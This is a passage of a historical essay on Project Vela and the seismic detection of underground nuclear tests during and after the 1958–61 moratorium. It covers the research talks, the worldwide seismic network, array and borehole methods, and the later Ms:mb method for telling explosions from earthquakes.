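The work then ended for political reasons. On 16 May the Paris summit collapsed over the U-2. On 27 May the chief Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, announced that his government had no doubts about the 1958 report, so it saw no need for research on its own territory. He still demanded that Soviet scientists participate fully in Western experiments. At the last session, on 30 May, an embarrassed Sadovsky could say only that test explosions were unnecessary unless a control system was likely soon, and that ordinary seismological research would apparently continue. Press argued against publishing separate national reports because they would reveal that the scientists had disagreed. Each delegation instead reported privately to its own diplomats.

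### Were the Soviet fears reasonable?

Tsarapkin warned that without proper safeguards his government would treat the Vela shots as weapons tests and consider itself free to resume testing. The safeguards he wanted would let Soviet scientists take part in the explosions, examine the inside of each device and veto any shot. He would not allow any decoupled shots. In December 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had already made a similar demand to examine the inside of devices used for peaceful nuclear explosions.

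A veto over decoupling experiments would have stopped the Americans from answering one of their most important questions. But the fear that research shots would serve the weapons programme had some basis.

The best evidence is from Lollipop. Eisenhower's science advisers complained that its site had "extensive and obvious" experiments on weapons effects built into tunnels near the planned explosion. Such experiments measure what a nuclear blast does to structures and equipment, so the armed forces would have learned something useful from them even if the bomb was an old one. Richards and Zavales also report that the Defense Department planned to combine seismic shots with studies of weapons effects.

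Bomb designers might also have learned something from Vela's explosions. At a meeting of senior officials in June 1960, recorded by the State Department, McCone explained that a designer needs sophisticated instruments to get useful information from a test, but that any explosion at least shows whether a device works. Vela also needed particular yields that the bombs in the stockpile did not provide. McCone wrote in *Memorandum for the Files by McCone* that the laboratories would have to add or remove nuclear material, and that for some yields they would go beyond anything they had tried with the older designs. The result might be off by 30%, and the smallest devices might fail altogether. He thought people could readily regard this as developing new weapons.

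Some officials also saw the research as a possible way to resume testing. A paper for the June meeting suggested that, without substantial agreement on research by the end of the month, the United States could announce dates for several Vela shots and fire them with or without Soviet consent, and that weapons tests might follow. On 27 June Eisenhower asked McCone why the country should not carry out unannounced tests, although he had publicly promised advance notice six months earlier. McCone replied that one or two tests in Nevada might stay secret, but that a useful series would probably become known.

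None of this shows that Vela was a cover for weapons work. The science advisers wanted to limit the nuclear explosions to useful seismic experiments, and Eisenhower's government did not fire any. At Livermore, the seismic programme interfered with preparations for weapons tests because it took over a tunnel that the laboratory had been keeping ready. But Soviet officials could not have known how the arguments in Washington would end, and the United States would have found it hard to explain the tunnels at Lollipop to them.

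### Opening the bombs

Under the first American offer on safeguards, the Soviets could watch each explosion, the Americans would limit the instruments they used, and both sides would guard the devices in a store beforehand. Soviet inspectors could look only at the outside of a device, so they would have learned little about whether it was a new design.

At the June meeting, officials looked for a bomb they could safely show to the Soviets. Herter suggested using British devices, which Soviet scientists could examine in Britain before the devices crossed the Atlantic. McCone thought this too cumbersome and doubted that the British had devices with the right yields. Kistiakowsky proposed old American "gun-type" bombs, which fire one piece of uranium into another. The design was crude and used a great deal of uranium, so revealing it would not help many countries build a bomb. But the AEC's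 experts said they could not make such a device with a yield below 1 kt, which made it less useful for studying the small explosions that were hardest to detect.

American law was another obstacle. The Atomic Energy Act barred the AEC from showing a device to the Soviets without declassifying it, and declassification might make the design available to every other country too. The government would need Congress to change the law.

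On 12 July 1960 the United States proposed that all three powers put outmoded weapons into a jointly guarded pool. Scientists from each country would be able to examine the inside of any device before Vela used it. The congressional committee on atomic energy tentatively consented. Jacobson and Stein point out that the offer was strange, because the United States was offering its main enemy secrets that it kept from most of its allies.

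Tsarapkin called the offer a step forward, but said that the Soviet Union planned no nuclear explosions and so would contribute nothing to the pool. The Americans would not create a pool alone, so they postponed the nuclear shots.

The United States gave up its demand for reciprocity in 1961. When the Geneva talks resumed on 21 March, Kennedy's negotiator, Arthur Dean, offered to let Soviet scientists examine the American research devices without showing any of their own. Kennedy would ask Congress for the necessary change in the law. The offer met one of the main Soviet demands, but it was part of a larger package that the Soviets rejected. They resumed testing less than six months later, before Vela had conducted any nuclear explosions.

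McCone had already told the June 1960 meeting that it would be wrong to launch a programme costing $75 million to $100 million if the negotiators were going to reject its results or could make no practical use of them. Funding went ahead anyway, partly because Vela by then had staff and contracts, and partly because it still offered some hope of solving the technical problem.

### What Vela exploded instead

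That left only chemical explosions. The Cowboy shots in Louisiana had already tested decoupling on a small scale. The United States invited British and Soviet observers to a larger explosion planned for 14 July 1960, on condition that American scientists could watch chemical explosions in Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviets refused to discuss the offer separately from the rest of the research, so only the British came.

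The rest of Vela continued. In September another *Briefing Paper for the President's Press Conference* (1960) said that parts of the project were well under way and that the government was considering how to do the remaining research given the Soviet position. The Advanced Research Projects Agency's *Project Vela Proceedings of Symposium, October 1960* covers the worldwide station network, a new observatory in Oklahoma's Wichita Mountains and a series of explosions for testing equipment.

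On 3 March 1960 the Soviets fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, in Central Asia, and the results bore directly on the dispute over magnitudes. They reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those expected from a 5 kt explosion under the conditions of the Rainier test. If so, the same amount of energy produced a much stronger signal there than in Nevada tuff, and American estimates based on Nevada overstated how hard it was to detect small explosions in that part of the Soviet Union.

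Albert Latter of RAND did not accept the report, because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. That was a fair objection at the time, and an exchange of records like the one the British proposed in May could have answered it. Richards and Zavales think the Soviet report was correct. They expect both the Kirgizia explosion and a 5 kt nuclear explosion under Rainier conditions to have a magnitude of about 4.5.

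## How much had detection improved when testing resumed in September 1961?

When the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, Project Vela had one working array of seismometers, in Oklahoma, and a contract for a worldwide network, of which at most one station was in place. American seismologists could probably detect smaller explosions than in 1958, and from farther away. But they were not much better at telling explosions from earthquakes, and the American and Soviet governments had not agreed on a new estimate of what a control system could do.

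### Where the time went

Detection research had little or no money for much of the 34-month moratorium. Vela's first order came in October 1959, so the work was funded for at most 23 months, and it had the large budget for only the last 14.

Buying equipment took up much of the remaining time. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey, which ran the worldwide network for Vela, published specifications for its instruments in November 1960, and a manufacturer won the contract early in 1961. The Berkner panel had hoped to re-equip 100 to 200 stations within a year. The Survey installed the first station in October 1961, 31 months after the panel's first report and a month after the moratorium ended.

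The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on test detection on 25–27 July 1961, five weeks before the Soviet Union resumed testing, and again in March 1963. The record of the first hearings was published as *Developments in the field of detection and identification of nuclear explosions* (1962). *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), a newsletter article from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a considerable advance between the two sets of hearings, so most of the improvements it lists were not ready when the moratorium ended.

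| Proposal of 1959 | State on 1 September 1961 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New instruments for 100–200 existing stations | Contract signed, headquarters open, at most one station in place | 90 stations by the end of 1963, about 120 in all |
| Arrays of 100 seismometers | One smaller array, built to the 1958 design | Much larger arrays from the mid-1960s |
| Unmanned stations every 170 km | Only planned | Negotiators discussed a handful in 1962–63 |
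| Seismometers in deep boreholes | Under test | Signals 5–10 times clearer, reported in 1962 |
| Use of surface waves | A few suitable stations, some older than the moratorium | Main results from 1963 onwards |
| Research explosions | Chemical only | Nuclear explosions after the moratorium |
| Better on-site inspection | No fast or cheap method | Still under study in 1963 |

### A standard station

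The worldwide network was meant to solve the problem of poorly calibrated stations, which had hampered the debate over Hardtack II. Such stations were normal for the time. According to the National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation*, most observatories at the end of the Second World War lacked properly calibrated instruments with a uniform response, and sufficiently accurate crystal clocks became readily available only after the war. If two such stations recorded different sizes for the same wave, nobody could tell whether the rock or the instruments had caused the difference.

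Every station in the new network received the same equipment. *The Albuquerque Seismological Lab WWSSN Film Chip Preservation Project* (2019) lists three short-period Benioff seismometers and three long-period Press-Ewing seismometers. In each set, one instrument measured north–south movement, one east–west and one up–down. (The Soviets had spent much of Technical Working Group II attacking the Benioff.) The short-period instruments were best for P waves and the long-period ones for surface waves, so each station could compare the two kinds of wave from the same event.

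Operators calibrated each seismometer by passing a known electric current through it and measuring how far the trace moved. This showed how much the instrument magnified ground motion, so analysts could compare the records. USGS (2014), the US Geological Survey's technical guide to the network, lists a short-period setting that magnified ground motion 50,000 times. At that setting, a movement of a ten-thousandth of a millimetre produced a trace five millimetres high. A crystal clock, checked against radio signals, gave analysts the accurate arrival times they needed to locate events.

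The network also made seismic data more widely available. Each station sent its photographic records to a data centre, which copied them onto film and sold copies to anyone for a nominal price.

None of this was available during the moratorium. The Commerce Department announced the network on 26 May 1961 in a press release reprinted in the New Mexico Geological Society's *The New U. S. Coast and Geodetic Survey Seismological Laboratory at Albuquerque* (1961). In the headline, the department promised better detection of earthquakes and monitoring of "Earth Vibrations" but did not mention nuclear tests. The Albuquerque laboratory, the network's headquarters, opened on 19 June, according to USGS. Jon Peterson trained the installers there and directed their work around the world, as he recalled in *Oral history interview with Jon Peterson* (1997). The Survey had 111 stations running by 1965 and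 installed the last one in Brasilia in 1971.

Accounts differ on when the network was developed. *Vela*, a short history by DARPA, as ARPA is now called, puts this later in the 1960s and in the 1970s, which is too late. Richards and Zavales say that six stations of the "new worldwide network" recorded a Soviet underground test on 11 October 1961, which seems too early. If the Survey installed its first standard station that month, most of the six were probably older stations that the Survey already ran or that later joined the network.

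The network also had no stations in China, France, or the Soviet Union and its allies. It could record Soviet tests only from outside the Soviet Union, so it was no substitute for the control posts that the diplomats were discussing.

### The array at Fort Sill

The Wichita Mountains Seismological Observatory, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, was the most important thing Vela had built. According to Gudzin and Hamilton's *Wichita Mountains Seismological Observatory* (1961), it was the first station with the instruments the Geneva experts had recommended in 1958. A Texas company, Geotechnical, ran it under the technical supervision of the Air Force office responsible for detecting nuclear tests. The United States planned seven such arrays.

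Richards and Zavales, citing Carl Romney's contribution to the July 1961 hearings, report that the array appeared able to detect magnitude 4 events, which they equate to 1 kt explosions, at more than 2,000 miles (3,200 km). Identification would not be reliable until an event approached the equivalent of 5 kt.

This was an advance on 1958, when the Bethe panel thought that an ordinary station would probably miss a 1 kt explosion more than about 650 km away. The array's distance helped as well as its design, because stations beyond the shadow zone receive stronger waves. A country could therefore hope to monitor some underground tests from outside the tester's borders. But the nearest Soviet territory, across the Bering Strait from Alaska, is about 5,700 km from Fort Sill, so a range of 3,200 km did not show that this array could monitor the Soviet Union.

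The 1 kt figure is less certain than the magnitude. Under the formula the Americans had defended at Geneva, magnitude 4 corresponds to 2.2 kt. Romney's other formula gives 1.4 kt and the Soviet one gives 0.5 kt. By March 1963, FAS was equating magnitude 4 with about two or three kilotons. Seismologists still had very few underground nuclear explosions from which to work out the conversion, so the yield estimate could change even though the array had not become any worse.

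The 5 kt figure for identification happens to match the Geneva experts' original claim, but the experts were describing the whole Geneva system, while Romney was describing one array. Gudzin and Hamilton wrote that nobody had yet determined what a control system with these instruments could do. Finding out would have required at least a small network of arrays.

Even at Fort Sill, the array design was still changing. *Visual Analysis of Data from Arrays at the Wichita Mountains Seismological Observatory* (Gerlach, Hamilton and Leichliter, 1963) describes four arrangements of short-period seismometers that the observatory operated over three years. It compares arrays that work about equally well in all directions with arrays that favour some directions, judging them by how much they helped analysts who read the records by eye.

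### Boreholes, filters and the sea floor

Other methods of detecting weak signals were less advanced. Surface noise weakens with depth, but a P wave from a distant event comes up from below, so an instrument in a borehole still receives it. Richards and Zavales date the main result to 1962, when researchers found that deep boreholes improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five or ten. That is equivalent to 0.7 to 1 unit of magnitude, close to the full unit the Berkner panel had hoped for. By 1965 contractors were measuring noise more than five kilometres down a well in Texas.

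Filtering the data from arrays also began to produce useful results in 1962. Simply adding up the records works less well in a small array, because the same noise wave passes under one instrument after another. But the noise crosses the array more slowly than the signal. At a later Vela observatory on the Cumberland Plateau, in Tennessee, some of the noise travelled at about 3.5 km a second, so it would take nearly 0.9 seconds to cross an array three kilometres wide. A distant P wave arrives steeply from below and crosses the same array in a quarter of a second or less. Analysts can use this difference to filter out much of the noise while keeping the signal.

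The same year, research showed that seismometers on the ocean floor could collect useful monitoring data. Many Soviet earthquakes happen around Kamchatka and the Kuril Islands, so instruments on the Pacific floor could in principle record them from much closer than instruments in Oklahoma could, without anyone entering Soviet territory.

Work on surface waves had started before the moratorium. In 1956 and 1957 the Lamont Geological Observatory of Columbia University installed long-period seismographs at widely separated sites for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme. According to the National Academies, Vela later used experience from these stations for its own network. Lamont's scientists had suitable instruments but few explosions to study during the moratorium, and they published their main comparison of surface waves from explosions and earthquakes in 1963.

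### Better instruments, little new agreement

Instruments improved most during the moratorium, although most of the better equipment had been ordered but not yet delivered. By September 1961 Vela had settled on a standard station, tried out the Geneva experts' equipment, and begun to test ways of reducing noise. A government that wanted to build a control system in 1962 would have been much better prepared than in 1958.

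Understanding improved more slowly. In January 1961 Bates listed the main unsolved problems. Seismologists needed to know more about the layers of the Earth's crust around the world, get stronger signals relative to noise, and find better ways to tell earthquakes from explosions at great distances. Inspectors needed much faster and cheaper methods. Work at Fort Sill had brought some progress on the signal-to-noise problem by July, but the other problems were still open when testing resumed. Estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes were still two or three times too high, as FAS reported in 1963.

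By September 1961, the two sides had not agreed on a new estimate of detection capability, either in Technical Working Group II or in the joint research talks of 1960. A design for a global network presented at Vela's October 1960 symposium was still based on Penney's 1958 proposal. The American treaty proposal had not changed much either. In March 1961, Kennedy's negotiators kept the limit of magnitude 4.75 for underground tests, which American experts estimated was equivalent to about 20 kt.

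On 28 August, three days before the moratorium ended, they offered to drop the magnitude 4.75 threshold if the Soviet Union accepted more control posts or more on-site inspections. Richards and Zavales call this "virtually" a desperation measure. The offer does not show that American scientists now trusted their instruments below that magnitude, since it depended on more of the posts and inspections that were meant to make up for weak instruments.

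### Would it have happened anyway?

The best reason to credit the test ban talks with this progress is the huge increase in funding for seismology. That increase began with the Berkner panel, which the State Department had requested to help the negotiators. The National Academies describe seismology before Vela as relatively primitive and dependent on a handful of dedicated workers, usually with minimal resources. Few governments in 1958 would have spent $20 million a year on such a field for its own sake.

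But seismology might eventually have received more money even without test ban talks, because federal spending was rising across American research. According to Richard J. Barber Associates, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 set off a sharper and longer rise in federal research spending than the Second World War or the Korean War had. ARPA itself was a product of that rise and had half a billion dollars to spend in its first full year.

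The armed forces also wanted better detection so that they could learn what the Soviet Union was testing. The Air Force had been listening for Soviet explosions before the moratorium began. Richards and Zavales say that the seven planned arrays were "designed explicitly to detect Soviet tests", which would have made them useful with or without a treaty. They attribute the new research efforts of about 1960 to seismology's perceived failure to support a test ban and to the need for information on foreign underground tests.

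Later budgets support this second explanation. According to the National Research Council, ARPA spent $31 million on seismic research and arrays in 1970, when the superpowers were testing underground regularly and a complete ban was not close. By the late 1970s, when they were negotiating one again, annual spending had fallen to between $8 million and $11 million, even before adjusting for inflation. If negotiations had been the main reason the funding continued, the budget should have risen.

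The two explanations probably apply to different parts of the programme. Sputnik alone does not explain the growth of seismology, because the field was still poor two years after the launch. The Air Force would probably have paid for better arrays and borehole instruments anyway, perhaps a few years later. It had much less reason to give calibrated seismographs to observatories around the world and let anyone buy the records. The negotiations seem to explain that better, since Eisenhower wanted Vela to be open. ARPA's later decisions support this distinction, because it stopped funding the network in 1967 but went on paying for seismic research and arrays. When Congress could not agree on moving the network to the Commerce Department, routine maintenance and training stopped.

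The contribution of the testing halt itself is harder to judge, because Eisenhower had tied it to the talks. Without a suspension, the negotiations might not have lasted long enough to produce Vela. But the halt also deprived seismologists of the underground explosions they most needed. If the United States had kept testing in Nevada, Vela could have recorded a series of weapons tests whose yield, time and place were known. Richards and Zavales conclude that monitoring improved most after the 1963 treaty, when seismologists had real underground tests to monitor.

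### What the network was good for

The worldwide network had its largest effect on the 1960s debate among geologists over whether the Earth's outer shell consists of large moving plates, a subject that hardly came up at Geneva. This theory, plate tectonics, is now accepted. The new stations located earthquakes more accurately, showing more clearly how they cluster in narrow belts where plates meet. The stations' records also showed which way the rock had slipped.

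Seismologists used first motion, the pattern of pushes and pulls around an earthquake, to work out how the fault had slipped. The Geneva experts had hoped to use this pattern to rule out explosions, but it also limits the possible directions of slip. In 1967 Lynn Sykes of Lamont used the network's records to study earthquakes on ocean-floor ridges. He found that the faults cutting across the ridges slipped in the direction geologists expected if new sea floor was spreading away from the ridges. First motion was a poor way to police a test ban, partly because small explosions give faint signals, but it worked well for large earthquakes recorded at many calibrated stations.

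The network recorded two of the century's great earthquakes, in the Kuril Islands in 1963 and in Alaska in 1964. USGS's *Preserving Historic Earthquake Records and Photos of the Instruments that Recorded Them* credits those recordings with several major discoveries, including undisputed evidence that the Earth's inner core is solid. After the Alaska earthquake, the Albuquerque staff also tried something close to the Berkner panel's plan to inspect suspicious sites by listening for aftershocks. Several seismologists reached Anchorage two days after the earthquake with more than 5,000 pounds of equipment and had the first portable recorder working the next day.

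The network ran until 1996 and left about 3.7 million film records, each covering one day from one instrument. With six instruments per station, that equals about 1,700 years of recording at a single station.

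## What was learned only after testing resumed?

Between October 1961 and May 1962, four underground explosions by three countries gave seismologists data they had been unable to collect during the moratorium. Stations thousands of kilometres away recorded Soviet and French tests, and American scientists discovered that their formula for converting magnitude into yield did not work everywhere. In July 1962 they also cut their estimate of the number of Soviet earthquakes by more than half. Comparing surface waves with P waves was a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes, but the first good evidence for it appeared in June 1963, too late to influence the test ban talks.

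### Four explosions in seven months

The Soviet Union carried out its first underground nuclear test on 11 October 1961 at Semipalatinsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. The test had a magnitude of about 4.8 and was recorded by a Swedish station and by the six stations that belonged to the American network or later joined it. In 1962 a Swedish defence report apparently identified it as an underground nuclear test, but Richards and Zavales say it was not widely known as the first Soviet one until the 1980s.

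This test could have shown the Americans that explosions in Kazakhstan were easier to detect than explosions in Nevada. Under Romney's formula, M = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y, a magnitude of 4.8 meant a yield of about 22 kt. Under a formula that seismologists fitted three decades later to Soviet tests, it meant about 3 kt. At least seven stations outside the Soviet Union had therefore probably recorded quite a small explosion, but nobody in the West knew its yield, so nobody there could tell how well the stations had done.

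The United States set off Gnome, an explosion with a known yield of 3 kt, in salt near Carlsbad, New Mexico, on 10 December 1961. Because its yield was lower than Logan's and signals from salt were thought to be weak, its waves should have been about a quarter as large as Logan's. They were larger than Logan's, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded them. The prediction was therefore too low by a factor of at least four, or 0.6 units of magnitude.

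According to Richards and Zavales, Gnome was the first clear sign to the Americans that the same yield could produce quite different magnitudes in different regions. The rock around the device affects how much of the energy becomes seismic waves, and the rock along the path affects how much of the signal survives the journey. (The Soviet chemical explosion in Kirgizia had been an earlier hint.)

The results from Gnome were much less encouraging about location. Analysts working from arrival times put the explosion about 130 km deep, but it was at about 350 metres. In February 1960 the Soviets had proposed to exempt any event deeper than 60 km from inspection, and to limit inspectors to 200 square kilometres around the estimated position. Gnome's estimated depth would have exempted it. Even if inspectors had gone, the real site would have been outside the area they were allowed to search.

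The error arose because P waves travel faster under some regions than others. They reached stations in the eastern United States up to 12 seconds earlier than they reached stations at the same distance in the west. At 8 km a second, a P wave travels almost 100 km in 12 seconds. A deep source can also make waves arrive early, so some of the difference in speed presumably appeared as false depth in the analysts' calculations.

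Seismologists can correct errors in an event's estimated location if they know exactly where some earlier events in the same area took place. For 19 explosions in Nevada, such corrections later reduced the average error from about 26 km to less than 3 km, using no more than 13 distant stations. That shrinks the area to be searched from about 2,100 square kilometres to less than 30. But the West had exact locations for almost no events inside the Soviet Union.

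On 2 February 1962 the Soviet Union tested again in eastern Kazakhstan, and the AEC announced the explosion the same day. Supporters of a test ban applauded the speed, though few if any of them knew about the October test. Earthquakes are rare in that part of Kazakhstan, which made the explosion easier to identify. The official yield estimate of 40 to 50 kt was probably much too high. If the AEC calculated it from the seismic magnitude using Nevada data, the later Soviet formula would give about 5 to 12 kt for the same magnitude.

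Six weeks later, American and British experts met in Washington to agree on what their stations could do from outside the Soviet Union. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1962) reports their conclusion that Western stations could detect Soviet events down to about magnitude 4.75 and locate them to within 10 to 20 km, but could not identify shallow earthquakes except at large magnitudes. The experts did not see "any prospect of identifying a given event as an explosion by seismic means alone". They were wrong, and seismologists published strong evidence against this view about fifteen months later.

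The fourth explosion was a French test in the Algerian Sahara on 1 May 1962. Several of the Coast and Geodetic Survey's new stations recorded it, and analysts estimated its yield at 30 to 50 kt. Together with the Kazakhstan tests, this test showed that a country could detect some foreign underground tests by national technical means (its own instruments, used without entering the other country's territory).

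Project Vela's scientists also found that explosions in alluvium, loose sand and gravel, gave signals a seventh as strong as in tuff and a fourteenth as strong as in granite. If signals are proportional to yield, a network that can just detect 1 kt in granite will miss anything below 2 kt in tuff or 14 kt in alluvium. In March 1963 Romney gave Congress similar estimates of 1 kt in granite, 2 to 6 kt in tuff and up to 20 kt in alluvium. A country could therefore weaken its signal more than tenfold by testing in alluvium instead of granite, without digging a cavity. But an explosion in alluvium would probably leave a hole visible on the surface.

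### Fewer Soviet earthquakes

The most useful new number in 1962 was a lower American estimate of how many shallow earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union each year, which came from earthquake records rather than an explosion. Earlier American estimates had been extrapolated from the records of just two years, 1932 and 1936. Using newer and better records, scientists cut the estimate from 100 a year to about 40 for events above magnitude 4.75, and from 600 to about 170 for events above magnitude 4.0. As recently as March, the American and British experts had agreed on 125 a year above magnitude 4.75.

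These reductions, by factors of 2.5 and 3.5, more than offset the 1.6-fold increase in comparable earthquakes that had caused so much trouble in January 1959.

Scientists could have made this correction during the moratorium, since earthquakes continued to occur. But the Americans had too few good stations, and perhaps too little interest in the question.

The Defense Department released its preliminary Vela results on 7 July 1962. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, they implied that detection and identification might be easier than earlier studies had indicated. The White House held a meeting on what to offer the Soviets in response. Introducing that meeting in *The Presidential Recordings*, Naftali (2001) notes that Doyle Northrup's Air Force superiors harshly criticized how he had handled the new information.

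### The failure of first motion

First motion, the basis of the Geneva system, turned out to be very unreliable. The P wave often grows gradually out of the background noise, so an analyst cannot tell which way the first swing went. The stricter rule the Americans adopted after Hardtack II led to fewer mistakes but also fewer usable readings.

American experts had not yet given up on first motion. In March 1963 FAS still described it as the most useful sign of an earthquake, and reported that deep boreholes and large arrays were making it easier to read. But the figures presented to Congress that month were poor. Of the 170 or so shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 each year, the planned system of national stations could definitely identify 20 as earthquakes. Another 75 would give some indication of being earthquakes, and the remaining 75 would give none without data from other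 stations.

The success rate was about 12%, compared with the 90% that the Geneva experts had hoped for. The comparison is a little unfair, because the experts were describing somewhat larger events and a network with control posts inside the Soviet Union. Still, after three years of Vela, better instruments had not made the method reliable.

### Comparing two kinds of wave

The method that worked uses the strength of the waves, so analysts do not have to read the direction of the first swing. An explosion mainly compresses the rock around it, which makes P waves efficiently. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and this shearing motion makes stronger shear waves and surface waves. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017), a study of North Korean tests, attributes the method's success at long range to this difference. An earthquake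 also usually involves a larger area and takes longer than an explosion with similar P waves, which favours slow surface waves.

Seismologists call the method Ms:mb, after the two magnitudes it compares. For a shallow event, it works like this:

1. Measure the body-wave magnitude, mb, from the P wave, which typically vibrates about once a second.
2. Measure the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, from waves that take about 20 seconds for each oscillation.
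3. Compare the two. If Ms is well below the usual value for earthquakes with the same mb, the event was probably an explosion.

Unlike first motion, comparing an event's surface-wave and body-wave magnitudes (Ms:mb) can provide positive evidence of an explosion. Analysts first have to rule out a deep earthquake, since those also produce weak surface waves.

Several people had parts of the idea early. The Berkner panel proposed looking for strong Love waves. Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who studied quarry blasts, noticed that distant records of nuclear explosions often had a strong P wave and no shear wave, which he called the "lonesome P". The pattern was not reliable enough to identify explosions, because many others produced visible shear waves.

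On 1 June 1963, James Brune and two colleagues published stronger evidence, a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions in California and Nevada. Among events with short-period waves of the same size, most earthquakes had surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any explosion. Before September 1961 they would have had fewer than ten underground nuclear explosions to study, most of them too small to record well at a distance. The paper appeared six weeks before the Moscow talks that produced the 1963 treaty, and Richards and Zavales think the discovery came too late to affect the negotiations.

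Vela Uniform set off a larger explosion, the 80 kt Long Shot device, on Amchitka in the Aleutian Islands on 29 October 1965, according to *The Nuclear Testing Program*. Its surface-wave magnitude was only 3.9. An earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude would have been expected to reach about 6.1, with surface waves roughly 160 times as large. This gap is much wider than the one Brune's team found. Size probably explains part of the difference, since surface waves grow faster than P waves as earthquakes get larger, but the Long Shot result also compares a single explosion with a calculated value. Two of the seismologists who studied Long Shot then used the method to identify two events in southern Algeria as underground nuclear explosions.

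The harder question for a test ban was whether the method would still work for small events. In 1971 Lambert and Alexander compared earthquakes and explosions in Nevada and found that it worked below mb 4. On average, the earthquakes had surface waves about six times as large as those from explosions with the same mb, and the two groups showed no sign of merging as the events got smaller. Their results did not become public until several years later.

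In 1983 Lynn Sykes and colleagues, estimating how much work would be left for inspectors, found that 90% of events of mb 4.5 or more could be recognised as earthquakes from their position alone, because they were more than 30 km deep or more than 25 km out to sea. Ms:mb could identify all the rest. Richards and Zavales conclude that Vela's worldwide network, with extra stations to improve detection in Europe and Asia, could have supported the kind of underground ban discussed in the early 1960s, with a limit at magnitude 4.75.

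The main weakness of Ms:mb is that it requires measurable surface waves. If a small event shows none, it may be an explosion, or an earthquake whose surface waves are hidden in the noise. When surface waves are detected, they can resolve a dispute. Some newspapers claimed that an event in Xinjiang on 16 May 1983 was a nuclear test by China for Pakistan. Richards concluded in 1992 that it was an earthquake, because it had surface waves.

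### What magnitude 4.75 really meant

The Soviet Union accepted the American limit of magnitude 4.75 in March 1960, when American experts thought it corresponded to about 19 or 20 kt. Richards and Zavales compare Romney's formula from that period with two that seismologists derived from far more explosions.

| Source of the formula | Formula | Log Y at magnitude 4.75 | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney, 1960 | M = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y | 0.85 ÷ ⅔ = 1.28 | about 19 kt |
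| Nevada, wet tuff, 1981 | M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 0.83 ÷ 0.81 = 1.02 | about 10 kt |
| Eastern Kazakhstan, 1992 | M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40 | about 2.5 kt |

The proposed treaty's limit looked equal but would have restricted the Soviets more than the Americans, and neither government seems to have known this when they agreed on it. At what became the main Soviet underground test site, a typical explosion of only 2.5 kt would have reached the limit, while the Americans could have tested up to about 10 kt in Nevada tuff. Opponents of the proposal had worried that it would let the Soviets go on testing weapons of nearly 20 kt.

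The Soviets could have moved their tests to ground that gave weaker signals, so the advantage might not have lasted. But the example shows how risky it was to write a magnitude into a treaty before anybody had calibrated the test sites.

### Who was right in 1959?

The American and Soviet formulas disputed at Technical Working Group II were about equally far from the later formula for Nevada. The later formula gives a 1 kt explosion a magnitude of 3.92, compared with 3.65 in the American formula and 4.2 in the Soviet one. Its slope of 0.81 is also about halfway between theirs. For Kazakhstan, both formulas predicted signals that were too weak, and the American one was further off.

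The delegations also disagreed about how many earthquakes a year were larger than a 1 kt explosion. The American estimate was 25,000 and the Soviet estimate was 3,000. Seismologists now estimate that about 7,500 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur worldwide each year. Under the tenfold rule, about 9,000 earthquakes a year would be larger than a 1 kt explosion in Nevada tuff, and about 2,700 would be larger than one at the Soviet test site.

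The Geneva experts' original assumption of 10,000 was therefore close for Nevada, the Soviet figure was close for Kazakhstan, and the American figure was much too high for both. The Soviets were partly lucky, because they had not yet tested underground and had based their argument on American explosions.

Romney's testimony to the Senate in January 1959 was the least accurate of the well-known estimates. The table compares it with later findings reported by Richards and Zavales. The magnitudes for 5 kt were calculated from the formulas above.

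| | Romney, 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, worldwide, per year | 20,000 | about 7,500 |
| Smallest events the Geneva system could reliably detect | magnitude 4–4.5 | magnitude 3–3.5, even with fewer stations |
| Magnitude of a 5 kt explosion | 4.37 | 4.49 in Nevada, 4.97 in Kazakhstan |
| Soviet and Chinese earthquakes indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions, per year | 100–500 | about zero |

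Two of these errors explain most of the last line. Romney's worldwide earthquake count was about 2.7 times too high. His magnitude for a 5 kt explosion was 0.6 too low for Kazakhstan, so he included about four times too many earthquakes in the comparison. Together, the errors inflated his estimate about elevenfold. Correcting them would cut his 100 to 500 events to roughly 10 to 50, assuming that explosions in China would have given signals as strong as those in Kazakhstan. Better identification methods, above all Ms:mb, resolved the remaining events by the early 1970s.

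All three of Romney's errors made monitoring look harder than it was. This need not mean he was biased, even though his employer, the Air Force, had little enthusiasm for a ban. It could be chance, since three independent errors will all fall on the same side a quarter of the time. It could also be the result of the deliberate caution that Fisk had admitted to, because multiplying several slightly cautious estimates can give a result that is far too cautious.

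The experts of 1958 were also partly wrong, because they correctly judged what seismology could do but relied on the wrong method. They expected the Geneva system to leave only 20 to 100 events a year unidentified at 5 kt, which now looks pessimistic. But they expected to achieve this with first motion, which would not have worked as well as they thought.

### Would the Geneva system have worked?

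Nobody built the network of about 170 control posts. Richards and Zavales argue that it would have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3. The United States had said it wanted magnitude 4, at which seismic waves are about ten times larger. Even the American and British experts of March 1962, who were not optimistic, predicted it would detect events down to magnitude 3.75.

The argument depends on comparing the Geneva system with a network designed in 1994, which had about 20 arrays and 30 single stations. That network's designers expected it to detect and locate events down to magnitude 3 to 3.5 in much of Eurasia and North America. The Geneva system would have had more than three times as many sites, nearly all of them arrays, so it ought to have done better.

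This is persuasive about the number of stations but less so about the date. The 1994 network would have had digital instruments and modern computers. A Geneva system that opened in 1965 would have relied much more on analysts reading records by eye and would probably have approached magnitude 3 only after years of upgrades. The 1994 figure was also a prediction. The CTBTO's current network is designed to have about 50 primary seismic stations, but Kitov found that its catalogue for part of Central Asia, including Lop Nur, is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0.

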